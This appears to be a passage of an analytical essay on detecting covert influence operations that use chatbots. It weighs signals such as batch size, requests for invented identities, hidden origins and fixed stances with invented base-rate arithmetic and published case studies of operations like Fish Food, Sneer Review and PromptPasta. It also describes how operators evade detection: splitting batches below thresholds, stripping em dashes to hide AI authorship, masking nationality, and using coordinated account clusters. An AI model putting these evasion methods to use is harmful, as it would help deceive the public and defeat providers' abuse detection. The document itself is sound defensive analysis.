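A request with no length limit is also weak evidence of good intent, because the AI agents in the discontinued field experiment wrote long comments while posing as people.

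### What a large batch is worth

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 reply-farming requests, of which 5,000 (0.5 per cent) come from influence operations. Suppose also that 60 per cent of those 5,000 requests ask for 30 replies or more, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, and they favour the rule by making large batches ten times as common in requests from influence operations as in other requests.

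The provider now flags every request for 30 or more replies:

operators' requests flagged: 5,000 × 0.60 = 3,000

other requests flagged: 995,000 × 0.06 = 59,700

share of flags that are right: 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 59,700) = 4.8 per cent

About 95 of every 100 flags would fall on people who weren't running an influence operation. The odds formula gives the same answer. Before the provider considers the number of replies, the odds that a user is an operator are 5,000 to 995,000, or 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 6 = 10, which raises the odds to 10 to 199. A large batch therefore makes it nearly ten times as likely that the user is an operator, but an honest explanation is still about twenty times as likely as a covert one.

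The rule also misses 2,000 of the 5,000 requests from operators. Any operator who hears about it can avoid it by asking for 29 replies, or for 15 twice.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of requests that come from operations. The next table varies only that share and keeps the 60 and 6 per cent fixed.

| Base rate (invented) | Operators' requests flagged | Other requests flagged | Flags that are right |
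|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 59,940 | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 3,000 | 59,700 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 59,400 | 9.2% |
| 5% | 30,000 | 57,000 | 34.5% |
| 10% | 60,000 | 54,000 | 52.6% |

With a likelihood ratio of 10, flags are right more often than wrong only if more than one request in eleven comes from an operation. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent, the ratio would have to exceed 199. If 60 per cent of operators still asked for large batches, fewer than about 0.3 per cent of other users could do so, and a few game makers and software testers might be enough to exceed that limit.

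A length limit would be much weaker evidence. If 80 per cent of operators and 60 per cent of other users set one (again, invented figures), the ratio would be 1.33. The chance that a request with a limit came from an operator would rise from 0.5 to about 0.7 per cent, too small an increase for any provider to use.

The same problem has appeared in real detection systems. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, a tool many researchers used to find bots on Twitter, on 4,134 accounts, about 40 per cent of which were bots. They then resampled the accounts so that only 15 per cent were bots. The tool was just as good at ranking bots above people, scoring 0.85 out of 1 both times. But a second score, which depends on how many of the flagged accounts are bots, fell from 0.77 to 0.50 because the mix of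 accounts had changed.

Even a filter with a low error rate can be wrong in most of its flags when harmful texts are rare. *SITO* (2026) reports a test in which a commercial safety filter wrongly flagged only 1.3 per cent of deliberately difficult but harmless English texts. But if 1 per cent of all texts were harmful, only 18 to 36 per cent of its flags would be right in the three categories where it had wrongly flagged any harmless texts. The invented rule for large batches wrongly flags 6 per cent of honest requests, more than four times the filter's rate.

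A balanced test can hide all this. Anthropic tests how Claude handles election-related requests with 300 harmful prompts and 300 legitimate ones, which is a reasonable way to check whether the model refuses the right things. On a test set with that mix, the rule for large batches would flag 180 requests from operators and 18 from other users, so 91 per cent of its flags would be right, compared with 4.8 per cent in the invented million.

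### Looking for a real base rate

Nobody seems to have published the share of reply-farming requests that come from influence operations. Related figures appear in Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), which uses public data from Anthropic on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude, while promotional writing made up more than 3.5 per cent. This suggests that many more marketers than campaigners might want a batch of comments. But the data show only the share of conversations on each topic, not how many replies anyone asked for or why.

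In a review of its work on the 2024 elections, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1 per cent of conversations touched on elections and that "a small proportion" of those broke its rules, mainly the ones on political campaigning. It didn't say how small, and someone can break a campaigning rule without running a covert operation.

Studies of social media give exact figures for the share of comments that bots write, but these are poor base rates for requests to a chatbot. In DFRLab's first sample from Telegram, bots wrote 96,684 of 2.9 million comments, or 3.3 per cent. An analysis of Moldovan Telegram channels in Kyiv Post found that 462 bots had written 12.8 per cent of comments between July and mid-September. With these base rates, 26 or 59 per cent of the flags in the invented example would be right. However, the researchers chose channels where they had reason to expect propaganda, and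 most genuine commenters never ask a chatbot to write for them. Honest requests also come from people like the café owner, the novelist and the software tester, and few of the replies they ask for end up on a Telegram news channel.

Public collections of chatbot conversations look more promising, because anyone can read the prompts. The best known is *WildChat* (2024), which gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and publish their chats. The first version has a million conversations, with times, rough locations and scrambled IP addresses that help link chats by the same user. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a later version that runs to July 2025. The public edition of that version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so it might be missing a batch of insults but would probably still include a batch of polite praise for a mayor.

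However, *WildChat* is a poor sample of ordinary users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared its later version with Microsoft's records of Bing Copilot and found that *WildChat* users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Much of the data also consists of repeated prompts rather than conversation. They counted 774 templates, each an identical 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations, which together made up 39 per cent of the data. The most common, which opened 200,698 conversations, told the model that it was an AI named Zexy chatting in a group for the game Blockman Go, and that it should be conversational and use playful emoji.

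As that template shows, the base rate depends on whether a researcher counts conversations or programs. Zexy's conversations probably come from one program, but they could outnumber all the batch requests in the collection. If a researcher counted each conversation as a request for casual replies, the base rate would mostly describe Zexy. Counting each program once would make a huge automated operation count the same as one person who asked for ten captions.

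Rarity is an even bigger obstacle. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) describes a search of *WildChat* and a similar collection for questions that contain misinformation. The researchers estimated that only about one in 500 *WildChat* conversations was relevant. Even after filtering by more than 200 keywords, they spent over 180 hours reading 26,000 conversations to find 309 usable questions. Covert requests for replies are probably much rarer. If one conversation in a thousand were a reply-farming request, and 0.5 per cent of those came from operators, a million conversations would contain five requests from operators.

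A reader would then have to recognise those five from their wording, which is the problem the base rate was supposed to help with. The dataset doesn't record who the users were or where the replies went. *ShareChat* (2025), which collects shared conversations from five chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, also lacks this information, and an operator would have little reason to share an incriminating chat.

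These collections could still be used to estimate how often honest users ask for 30 or more replies. If operators are rare, nearly all the requests for replies in a public dataset come from honest users, so the share of all requests that ask for 30 or more is a good estimate of the honest share. In the invented million, 6.27 per cent of all requests ask for that many, compared with 6 per cent of those from honest users. A researcher could get this number without identifying any operators, by searching for requests for comments or replies, removing repeated templates and counting how many each user wanted. The result would be better than a guess, though it would describe *WildChat*'s unusual users rather than the public.

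Until someone publishes such a count, it is reasonable to think that large batches are somewhat more common among operators, who need many replies, than among people who need one. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because operators with good software ask for one reply at a time. A request for fifty comments gives a provider a reason to read the rest of the prompt, but the number alone would not justify refusing the request, let alone banning the user, and a twelve-word limit adds almost no evidence of intent.

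## What does a request for many different voices reveal?

The mayor's supporter asked for twenty comments that sounded like different people. People ask for variety mostly for ordinary reasons, though this instruction looks more incriminating than the number of comments because an astroturfer has to imitate a crowd of strangers. The table lists four kinds of variety, from the weakest evidence of an intent to deceive to the strongest.

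| What varies | Invented prompt | Most plausible honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Give me ten versions of this reply about our Sunday opening hours." | A/B testing: the café tries different versions on different customers and keeps the one that works best |
| Tone | "Answer this news story eight ways, from delighted to furious." | The press officer hasn't decided how the mayor should sound |
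| Invented identity | "Comment on the car-free Sundays as a nurse, a veteran, a student and a shopkeeper." | A drama script, or a simulated audience for a council that wants to anticipate reactions |
| Account | "Write nine comments: three for the first account, three for the second, three for the third." | A freelancer runs the official accounts of three shops |

No provider has published data on how often operators and honest users make each kind of request. The requests are therefore ordered by how many honest explanations each could have.

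**Wording.** Almost anyone who asks for more than one reply wants the replies to differ, so a request for different wordings has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Operators have an extra reason to vary the text, because repetition has exposed many networks, but some don't vary it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria in which one group of accounts posted identical narratives within moments of each other.

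Mixed tones make a batch look a little more like the work of several people, but this is weak evidence. One person can be cheerful in one reply and sarcastic in the next, and Sprout Social's tool offers four tones for a single company's answer.

The press officer can post the best of ten wordings, but can't honestly post "Thirty years a nurse here and I've never slept so well." At most one or two of the identities in the prompt are likely to fit the person typing it. Someone will therefore have to lie about who they are, unless the user doesn't intend to post the replies as real comments or is drafting them for a real nurse and a real veteran who have agreed to take part.

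A false identity can also make a single reply a lie. "Good on the mayor" is harmless on its own, but adding "as a nurse" makes a factual claim that a reader who knows the hospital might be able to disprove.

Still, playwrights, game makers and researchers who simulate social networks also need a range of characters, and they could use much the same ones as operators do. According to Meta, an Iranian network aimed at several African countries posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates. Accounts in a smaller Iranian network claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (Axios, 2026) describes these accounts as posing as everyday Americans. OpenAI found that the users behind Data Center Bandwagon also posed as everyday Americans.

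Meta doesn't report that either Iranian network asked a model to write *as* a nurse or a student. The operators had put those identities in the accounts' profiles, where readers could see them whatever the comments said. An operator who has set up Denise's profile can ask for a plain comment about pedestrians, and automated systems can store personas and send them to the model one at a time. A prompt with no identities in it is therefore weak evidence of harmless intent.

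The Iranian users who invented seven journalists asked for less specific voices than a nurse or a veteran. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that, after the articles appeared, they asked ChatGPT for comments that could pass as coming from people reacting to the coverage. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operation "Bogus Bylines" and covers this part of it under the heading "Mass commenting". A novelist might want invented readers to respond to an invented article, but these articles were appearing in real publications, and honest journalists rarely need AI to write their readers' reactions.

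A user who assigns each text to an account tells the provider how many names will appear on the replies, which the provider usually has to guess. It is then very unlikely that the user plans to pick one reply and discard the rest. The accounts might be imaginary, as in test data for a new app, or they might belong to different, openly identified owners. If the freelancer posts one comment each from the café, the bakery and the bookshop, readers know which business each comment comes from, although the comments are less independent than they look.

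Meta found a covert version of this division of labour in a network run from Israel, probably for several paying clients. The operators ran main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. They also ran clusters of automated accounts around these, whose AI-written comments fitted the posts they appeared under and made the main accounts look popular. The operators called the tactic "Mother-Child". Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, but it doesn't say how many were "child" accounts. A prompt that included the term "Mother-Child" and a list of accounts would be hard to read as innocent.

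### Fish Food

An operation can also make its posts seem to come from several people without asking the model for different voices. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users, at least some of whom were probably in Russia, usually wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's name. Those were propaganda but not astroturfing, because readers could see who was behind them.

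The main user also had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English. Investigators found exact matches for these comments posted by X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI called the operation "Fish Food" because the ChatGPT users seemed to be feeding both Rybar and a wider group of accounts.

One prompt produced seven tweets, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57. The accounts that posted them had over 600,000 followers and 827 followers, respectively, in late January 2026. The 150,000 figure comes from the case study in OpenAI's report; the report's summary gives only "tens of thousands" of views.

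This batch is the basis for OpenAI's judgment that an account's popularity matters more than the use of AI. The reasoning is sound, though limited. All six texts came from the same model and prompt, so AI authorship can't explain why one did so much better than another.

Follower count may not explain the whole gap, however. The bigger account had roughly 725 times as many followers but about 2,600 times as many views, so it got between three and four times as many views per follower. X's ranking system, the time of posting or the tweets themselves could account for the rest. The comparison also includes no tweets written by people, so it can't show whether readers respond differently to AI text.

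### What the six accounts prove

Seven tweets is a normal number to ask for. From the prompt alone, the user might have wanted to post only the best one, or all seven on Rybar's own account.

The posts on X rule out both of these explanations. Six strangers would not independently write six texts that match the same ChatGPT conversation word for word, so the accounts must have had a common source.

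The matches don't prove that one person controlled all six accounts. OpenAI could not establish how the texts reached the accounts, which also seem to have posted material that its models hadn't written. An account with 600,000 followers might well belong to a real influencer who accepts ready-made posts, out of conviction or for money. In that case the arrangement would be closer to Impact, the app that offered supporters drafts to paste, than to a set of sockpuppets.

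Other requests by the same user fit either possibility. The user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, which included running X and Telegram accounts and a network of "amplifiers". Running accounts suggests that Rybar controlled them, while amplifiers could be anybody willing to repeat a message. Readers were misled about the source in both cases, but a platform would need to know whether Rybar controlled an account before deciding whether it was fake.

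On Telegram, four accounts each posted a text from the same batch, and two of the posts quoted the other two. To a reader, the accounts would also have appeared to be responding to one another, but a single ChatGPT user had obtained all four texts.

The request most like the mayor's batch came in August 2025, when a user pasted in an article from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar, and asked for a set of comments on it. The article accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. Three of the comments appeared on three Telegram channels, each with a link to the article. A press officer promoting an article might make the same request. Only the posts on the three channels show that the comments were presented as if they came from separate sources.

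OpenAI doesn't report that the user asked for different voices in any of these prompts. The user may have, but there was little need, because the accounts came with their own names, pictures and followers. Many had tens of thousands of followers, which probably explains why OpenAI rated Fish Food at the top of Category 3, while most commenting campaigns are rated Category 2 or lower.

### One voice can deceive too

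A check for many different voices would have missed part of a campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), people who were very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Among other things, they asked for replies to posts by real users of Substack, a newsletter platform. The replies all came from the institute's own account, covered a range of topics, and typically invited people to follow the institute.

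The number of speakers was not suspicious, because a single organisation was commenting under its own name and openly looking for followers, as a small think tank might. A provider that saw only these requests would probably have assumed the users were marketers or engagement farmers.

The deception was about who was speaking. The users told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. The institute published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia and critical of Western countries. The users hadn't generated the articles on its website with ChatGPT, and most of those OpenAI checked weren't the institute's own work. Of 36 articles linked to named experts, 34 had been published elsewhere first. One article, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

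Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner.

The institute disputes this picture. In a description quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it says it operates in Israel, publishes original research, and fully attributes the other scholars' work in its library. It also objected angrily to the French newspaper Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings. Brandt notes that the statement carried no person's name and didn't address UNICEF's denial. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not work out how they were connected to the users in Russia. So it isn't clear that the whole institute was a front,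 though whoever requested its Substack replies was hiding where they came from.

Unlike a fake crowd, which makes one opinion look like twenty, a fake institute needs only one voice to make an interested party look like a neutral expert. In No Bell, another operation that probably originated in Russia, an operator used ChatGPT to write articles on African politics. News sites published many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin existed.

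The IBI campaign used more voices on other platforms. Some of its posts there came from accounts that looked like ordinary people, were probably fake, and did little except share the institute's articles. On Instagram, Meta found invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees, with AI-generated portraits and videos in which the same invented people talked to the camera. Nobody could have learned from the Substack requests alone that the single voice there was one of several.

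### Requests to hide an origin

A user can ask a model to hide the writer's nationality in one reply or in fifty, so a provider should weigh that request separately from the number of voices. The provider should also distinguish hiding where a writer comes from, as the IBI users did, from hiding that a machine wrote the text.

The user behind No Bell wanted to hide the use of AI. According to OpenAI, this user sometimes asked for text without em dashes, which many readers associate with AI, and for the style of a human journalist. This didn't always work. In an article on a Ghanaian website, somebody had removed the dashes from ChatGPT's original and left the text garbled.

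Such requests are poor evidence of an influence operation because so many other people make them. A café manager may dislike the usual chatbot style and want replies that sound like the café. A student may want an essay that gets past a teacher, and there are presumably far more such students than people running influence operations. These students and engagement farmers belong in the comparison group with honest users because they aren't running influence operations either.

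Requests to hide a nationality are probably rarer, but some innocent requests resemble them. A Polish plumber in Leeds, for example, might ask a chatbot to make his replies to customers sound like a native speaker's so that people understand him and take him seriously. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI put translation in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, and help with a second language surely belongs there too.

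One useful test is whether a request would still make sense if readers knew who had written the reply. The plumber's customers benefit from clear English even if they know he is Polish. An instruction to remove clues that the author is Russian makes sense only if readers aren't supposed to know.

That still doesn't prove bad intent. A Russian exile who criticises the Kremlin anonymously could have a good reason to remove the same clues, and so could someone tired of being insulted about their nationality. But the IBI users also lied to readers about who was speaking, while the exile only withholds that information. A request to hide an origin is much stronger evidence of bad intent when the same user also claims a different origin, or speaks for an institution that does.

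OpenAI could also see the prompts in Russian, the replies in English and the explicit instruction to hide the connection. Readers couldn't see the prompts or the instruction, so they had to rely on slips in text that ChatGPT hadn't written, such as an article on the institute's website about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the nickname of the German coalition of red, yellow and green parties.

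### Adding the signals together

These features overlap, so they shouldn't be treated as separate evidence against the user. In a hypothetical example, requests for invented identities are four times as common among operators as among other users. Half of operators ask for text that doesn't seem AI-written, whether or not they want identities, compared with 10 per cent of other users. The second feature has a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷ 10 = 5, and multiplying the two ratios gives 4 × 5 = 20.

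That would be right only if honest users who want invented identities were no keener than others on natural prose. They probably are keener, because a playwright wants the nurse to sound like a nurse and not like a chatbot. The correct calculation is:

LR(both) = LR(identities) × P(natural prose | operator who wants identities) ÷ P(natural prose | honest user who wants identities)

If 25 per cent of the honest users who want identities also ask for natural prose, the last two terms give 50 ÷ 25 = 2, and the combined ratio is 4 × 2 = 8. With the earlier invented base rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance that the user is an operator is about 4 per cent with a ratio of 8 and about 9 per cent with a ratio of 20. A provider that just multiplied the two signals would more than double its estimate, and the people it wrongly suspected would include many playwrights.

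## What does a fixed stance reveal?

A fixed stance is weak evidence of an operation, because people with opinions nearly always want replies that share them, whether they are volunteering for a campaign or promoting a café. The mayor's supporter wanted all twenty comments on the mayor's side, and all four of the OpenAI cases compared earlier also had a fixed stance.

Some honest users want both sides, such as a teacher preparing a debate or a programmer filling a test page with arguments, so a fixed stance is probably a little more common among operators. Suppose 90 per cent of operators ask for replies on one side, compared with 75 per cent of other users. The likelihood ratio is then 90 ÷ 75 = 1.2, which raises the chance that the user is an operator from 0.5 per cent, the invented base rate used earlier, to 0.6 per cent.

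A provider can learn more about the user's intent from when the user chose the stance, which posts it applies to, whose interests it serves, and what it leaves out.

### A stance chosen in advance

Unlike most people, operators have often chosen their position before they read a post, as the leaked instructions from the "Digital Yard Signs" network showed. Linvill and Warren found that the network's replies mentioned whatever issue the original post raised, so a single position on Trump could be used in replies to posts about almost anything. The Kenyan user who asked for fifty tweets at a time had also chosen the core messages before turning to Claude. Anthropic concluded that the model mainly supplied volume and an appearance of authenticity.

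Press offices also decide their stance in advance. A mayor's staff, for example, agrees on what to say about car-free Sundays before any reporter calls. A fixed stance therefore suggests that a campaign is behind the request, but most campaigns are open about who they are.

The evidence gets stronger when the user attaches the stance to posts about something else. Praise for the mayor would be odd beneath a story about a school play, though normal beneath one about the high street. Rudnev's defenders did something similar when they complained about *Rolling Stone*'s journalism under its music posts. Anthropic describes users doing the same with news articles. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic, who produced content for a radio station, told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude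 to add political angles to stories that had none.

Advertisers and enthusiasts also steer conversations towards their favourite subject, but they usually do so under one name and have less need for twenty replies that seem to come from different people.

### Causes that share only a sponsor

In 2025 OpenAI banned users linked to STORM-2035, a probably Iranian operation that it had first disrupted the previous August. The users wrote their prompts in Persian and usually asked for about a dozen tweets at a time, in English or Spanish. The tweets supported Venezuela, Cuba, the Palestinians, Scottish independence, Irish reunification and the rights of Latinos in the United States. Accounts posing as residents of the countries concerned then posted them on X.

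Any one of these batches could have come from a sincere activist, and someone on the international left might support every cause on the list. But the operation also praised Iran's military and diplomatic strength, sometimes from accounts that posed as Latinos, which is harder to explain without a sponsor in Tehran. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a similar mixture from China that covered Hong Kong, American politics, and Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in the South China Sea.

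An investigator can usually think of a government that would welcome any given set of opinions, especially after learning where the user lives, so it is easy to read too much into a match. The match is better evidence if the investigator names the likely sponsor first and then checks whether later requests fit.

Commercial operators may have no consistent politics. LKM ran about 70 invented news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic found that the network's political position depended on who was paying, and that it rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Some customers may have had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who they were. Less than 4 per cent of the articles, 318 in all, were about Congo, and these typically backed its government.

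The Digital Yard Signs network may have had clients too. It posted more than 1,200 times about a Republican Senate primary in Ohio, backing Frank LaRose over Bernie Moreno, and more than 2,800 times about a Republican House primary in Arizona, backing Blake Masters over Abraham Hamadeh. Party loyalty doesn't explain why it took sides between Republicans in two distant states. Having clients would, but so would an operator with strong personal preferences.

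An honest PR agency might also write for a brewery on Monday and an alcohol charity on Tuesday. A stance that changes with the client is good evidence of hired work, but the work is covert only if readers can't find out about the client.

### Subjects that the user rules out

Suppose a bicycle shop secretly pays for comments about car-free Sundays. Its prompt might ask for twenty comments from enthusiastic residents and add that none should mention the shop. Unlike a resident, the shop would have a reason to make that rule.

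The Emirati operation used the same kind of rule in speeches. Its operator had Claude write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the United Arab Emirates. UN experts had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan, so the Emirates were an obvious subject for the testimony. According to Anthropic, people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, kept the movement's name out of their first Instagram posts so that its propaganda would look like neutral news.

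Many banned subjects have more mundane explanations. The rule in Tech and Tariffs against showing Xi Jinping may have reflected caution about drawing China's leader as much as a wish to hide a sponsor. A ban is strong evidence only when it conflicts with the identity claimed in the replies, and a provider often has to know or guess the sponsor to notice the conflict.

### Sneer Review

An operation doesn't need to take only one side either. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, who wrote comments both praising and criticising the closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Most of their prompts were in Chinese. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

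The users mainly requested short comments in English and Chinese, with a few in Urdu. Many appeared on TikTok and X, and some on Reddit, Facebook and other sites. Typically, a main account posted first and other accounts replied, so the operation wrote both the post and what looked like the public's reaction to it. One TikTok video announced that shutting down USAID was "just the #BEGINNING!" ChatGPT had written the channel's name, the subtitles and every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot. The accounts were carelessly disguised: one with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and others with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English.

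OpenAI says that all of the content closely matched China's interests, but doesn't explain how opposite views on closing USAID both did. Praising the closure might have served China by welcoming the end of a rival's aid programme, and criticising it by embarrassing the American government. The operators may also have just wanted to start an argument. Some of the comments supporting the closure said it was necessary because tariffs had caused economic hardship. They defended one Trump administration policy by complaining about another, so a program that recorded only their position on USAID would have missed the complaint about tariffs.

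The operation took one side on other subjects. It got its name from a campaign against *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The users had ChatGPT write dozens of critical comments about the game, then a long article claiming that it had faced a widespread backlash. According to KPBS (2025), Ben Nimmo told reporters that the China-linked operations in OpenAI's report had covered many countries and topics, "even including a strategy game".

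The operation also targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. It posted a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film, then generated shocked comments about it in English and Urdu. OpenAI found 220 of these comments and inferred that the operation had written most of the 199 displayed on the TikTok video. That seems likely, although the two totals alone don't show how many of the 220 were posted.

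The clearest evidence of a covert operation was a performance review that the users had ChatGPT write. It described how they had set up and run the operation, including its timelines, its target platforms and the routine of logging in to check each account. This description closely matched what investigators saw on social media.

The operation seemed to be just starting when OpenAI stopped it. Its two TikTok videos together had 25,000 likes, and its main X account typically got about 10,000 views per tweet. OpenAI would put the operation at the low end of Category 3 if those figures were genuine, but had reason to doubt them because so many of the comments were fake.

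The same report describes Uncle Spam, another Chinese operation, which argued on X and Bluesky both for and against tariffs. OpenAI thought it was probably trying to exploit existing divisions in America rather than promote an ideology. To a provider, a request for five comments in favour of tariffs and five against might look like preparation for a lesson.

A request that doesn't ask for a single side would usually be evidence that the user isn't an operator. In the invented figures above, 10 per cent of operators and 25 per cent of other users make such requests. That ratio of 0.4 lowers the chance that the user is an operator from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. But operators could easily exploit a provider that treated balance as a sign of innocence, because adding a few comments for the other side takes very little effort.

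### PromptPasta

An operation can also end up on both sides, apparently without meaning to. In August 2025 Alethea described a network of at least 400 X accounts that had together posted an average of 390 times a day over the previous 90 days, or about once a day per account. All of the posts were replies to accounts outside the network, often made 5 to 15 minutes after the original post and sometimes within a minute.

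Alethea called the technique "PromptPasta", after "copypasta", a block of text that people copy and paste around the internet. PromptPasta rephrases the same message each time instead of repeating it word for word. For example, replies in this network repeatedly called the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, "honest" and "transparent".

The accounts' message was less consistent on other subjects. In January 2025, about a fifth of the posts mentioned the television host Rachel Maddow. Some attacked her, as one might expect from accounts posing as Trump supporters, but others praised her, and at least one account did both.

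The biggest split concerned the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. In May and June about 140 of the accounts turned to this subject, and many praised Attorney General Pam Bondi for signalling that she would release the files. On 7 July the Justice Department said it would not release a "client list". Some accounts then defended the decision, while others accused the administration of a cover-up. NBC News' *A MAGA bot network on X is divided over the Trump-Epstein backlash* reports that, within one minute, the same account warned a Trump supporter against judging Bondi too harshly and told another that Bondi or the leaders of the FBI should resign.

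Alethea thinks the model was reflecting the news and social media posts around it instead of following a script. Alethea's head of investigations, C. Shawn Eib, told NBC News that the split resembled the reaction of real Trump supporters and might have followed posts by prominent influencers. Nobody outside the operation knows what its prompts said, so several explanations are possible.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
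|---|---|---|
| The model drifted with the posts it answered | Each reply takes the side of the post above it | Plausible, but Alethea doesn't compare every reply with its source post |
| The prompt asked for the voice of a typical Trump supporter | Replies divide when real supporters do, whatever the post above says | Real supporters divided at the same time |
| The prompt named people to praise but didn't cover Epstein | Praise for those people continues while other replies vary | One cluster kept praising Leavitt, but others turned on Bondi |
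| The operator wanted both sides | Different accounts take different sides, each consistently | At least one account contradicted itself within a minute |

The second explanation is the strongest rival to drift. Trump's supporters were divided. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a post by Trump defending his administration over Epstein drew more than 48,000 replies on Truth Social, many angry or confused. A model told to sound like a Trump supporter could have produced either view without copying the post it was answering. If the person who received the warning about Bondi had been attacking her, the warning fits this explanation better than it fits drift. Matching each reply to its source post would be a good test.

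A deliberate split is less likely. An operator who wanted to fake an argument would presumably give each side its own accounts, because a single account arguing both sides would reveal that the argument was fake.

Alethea sells detection services, and its study ends by promoting its Artemis platform. *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns*, Alethea's summary for communications teams, warns them not to rely solely on traditional media monitoring. The company therefore benefits if readers believe that AI-written variation defeats ordinary methods. This is a reason to be cautious about how hard the network was to find, but hardly a reason to doubt that it existed, since researchers at Clemson University also tracked it and NBC News published examples of the contradictions.

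The contradictions are better evidence of intent than the praise. A sincere person can praise Leavitt every day but can't hold both views of Bondi in the same minute. A provider that sees one customer request opposite opinions for the same named account has good evidence that the account's opinions are invented. The customer could still be a novelist or an engagement farmer. The provider would also miss the contradiction if it looked at only one of the two calls.

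### Agreement and rebuttal

Engagement farmers probably prefer agreeable or neutral replies, because somebody who wants followers has little reason to insult people. The AI replies that annoyed Simon Willison were banal comments and questions. But the evidence is limited, and anger can attract attention too.

Accounts run for money can also lean politically. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and channels that used AI-generated presenters and deepfakes to discuss world affairs. One invented presenter appeared on 154 channels. Much of the commentary was factual and unbiased, but anti-Western and pro-China views recurred. Sadek and Turner thought some of the channels might exist to earn money, and could not confirm that they were coordinated. They studied mainly videos, so their findings don't show whether engagement farmers' replies tend to agree with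 the posts they answer.

Operations post both supportive and critical replies. Sneer Review supported its own video about Baloch and attacked a Taiwanese game. The PromptPasta accounts replied warmly to supporters of the SAVE Act, a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote, and criticised Democrats who opposed it.

The best argument for treating rebuttals as worse comes from Donati and Song's experiments, in which opposing comments shifted attitudes and supportive ones had no clear effect. If forged comments work the same way, a covert batch of rebuttals could do more harm than a batch of praise. But an honest critic's comments would have the same effects, so the experiments don't show that people who ask for rebuttals are more likely to be operators.

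ChatGPT's refusal to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying doesn't support the idea either, because someone can disagree with Li without abusing him. Agreement can also be crueller than rebuttal. The shocked comments about Baloch agreed with the video above them, when a rebuttal would have pointed out that the accusation was false.

Fact-checkers mostly write rebuttals, and patients' groups write them to answer false medical claims. A provider that treated disagreement as suspicious would make this work harder and favour whoever posted first, often a politician or a large news outlet.

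### Why the political side must carry no weight

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's definition of influence operations mentions a political side, and the companies' cases show why. The Kenyan user praised a government minister, the Bangladeshi fake-news program promoted a party that had lost power, and LKM's customers could buy support for either side.

The side the replies are meant to take is also poor evidence of intent, because operators borrow opinions that many people already hold. OpenAI notes that foreign operations have long exploited local issues and sincere beliefs. Suppose 80 per cent of operators' requests about data centres are for replies opposing them, compared with 70 per cent of everyone else's. The second figure is close to the share of Americans who opposed local data centres in the Gallup poll. The likelihood ratio for opposition would then be only about 1.1.

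A provider has good reason to ignore stance even if one side sometimes attracts far more operators than the other. If the ratio were 5 and the base rate 0.5 per cent, more than 97 of every 100 people under suspicion would still be innocent, and all of them would be on the same side of a public argument. The rule for large batches also affects mostly innocent people, but they can hold any opinion. Making it harder for one side to speak would distort public debate, which is the harm the provider is supposed to prevent.

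The estimate would probably be wrong anyway. A provider knows only the operators it has caught, and it catches more where it looks harder. It may also have a stake in the argument, as OpenAI does in the debate over data centres. An operator who learned which side attracted suspicion could switch sides in the next prompt, but a sincere opponent of data centres would have to keep quiet or accept the suspicion.

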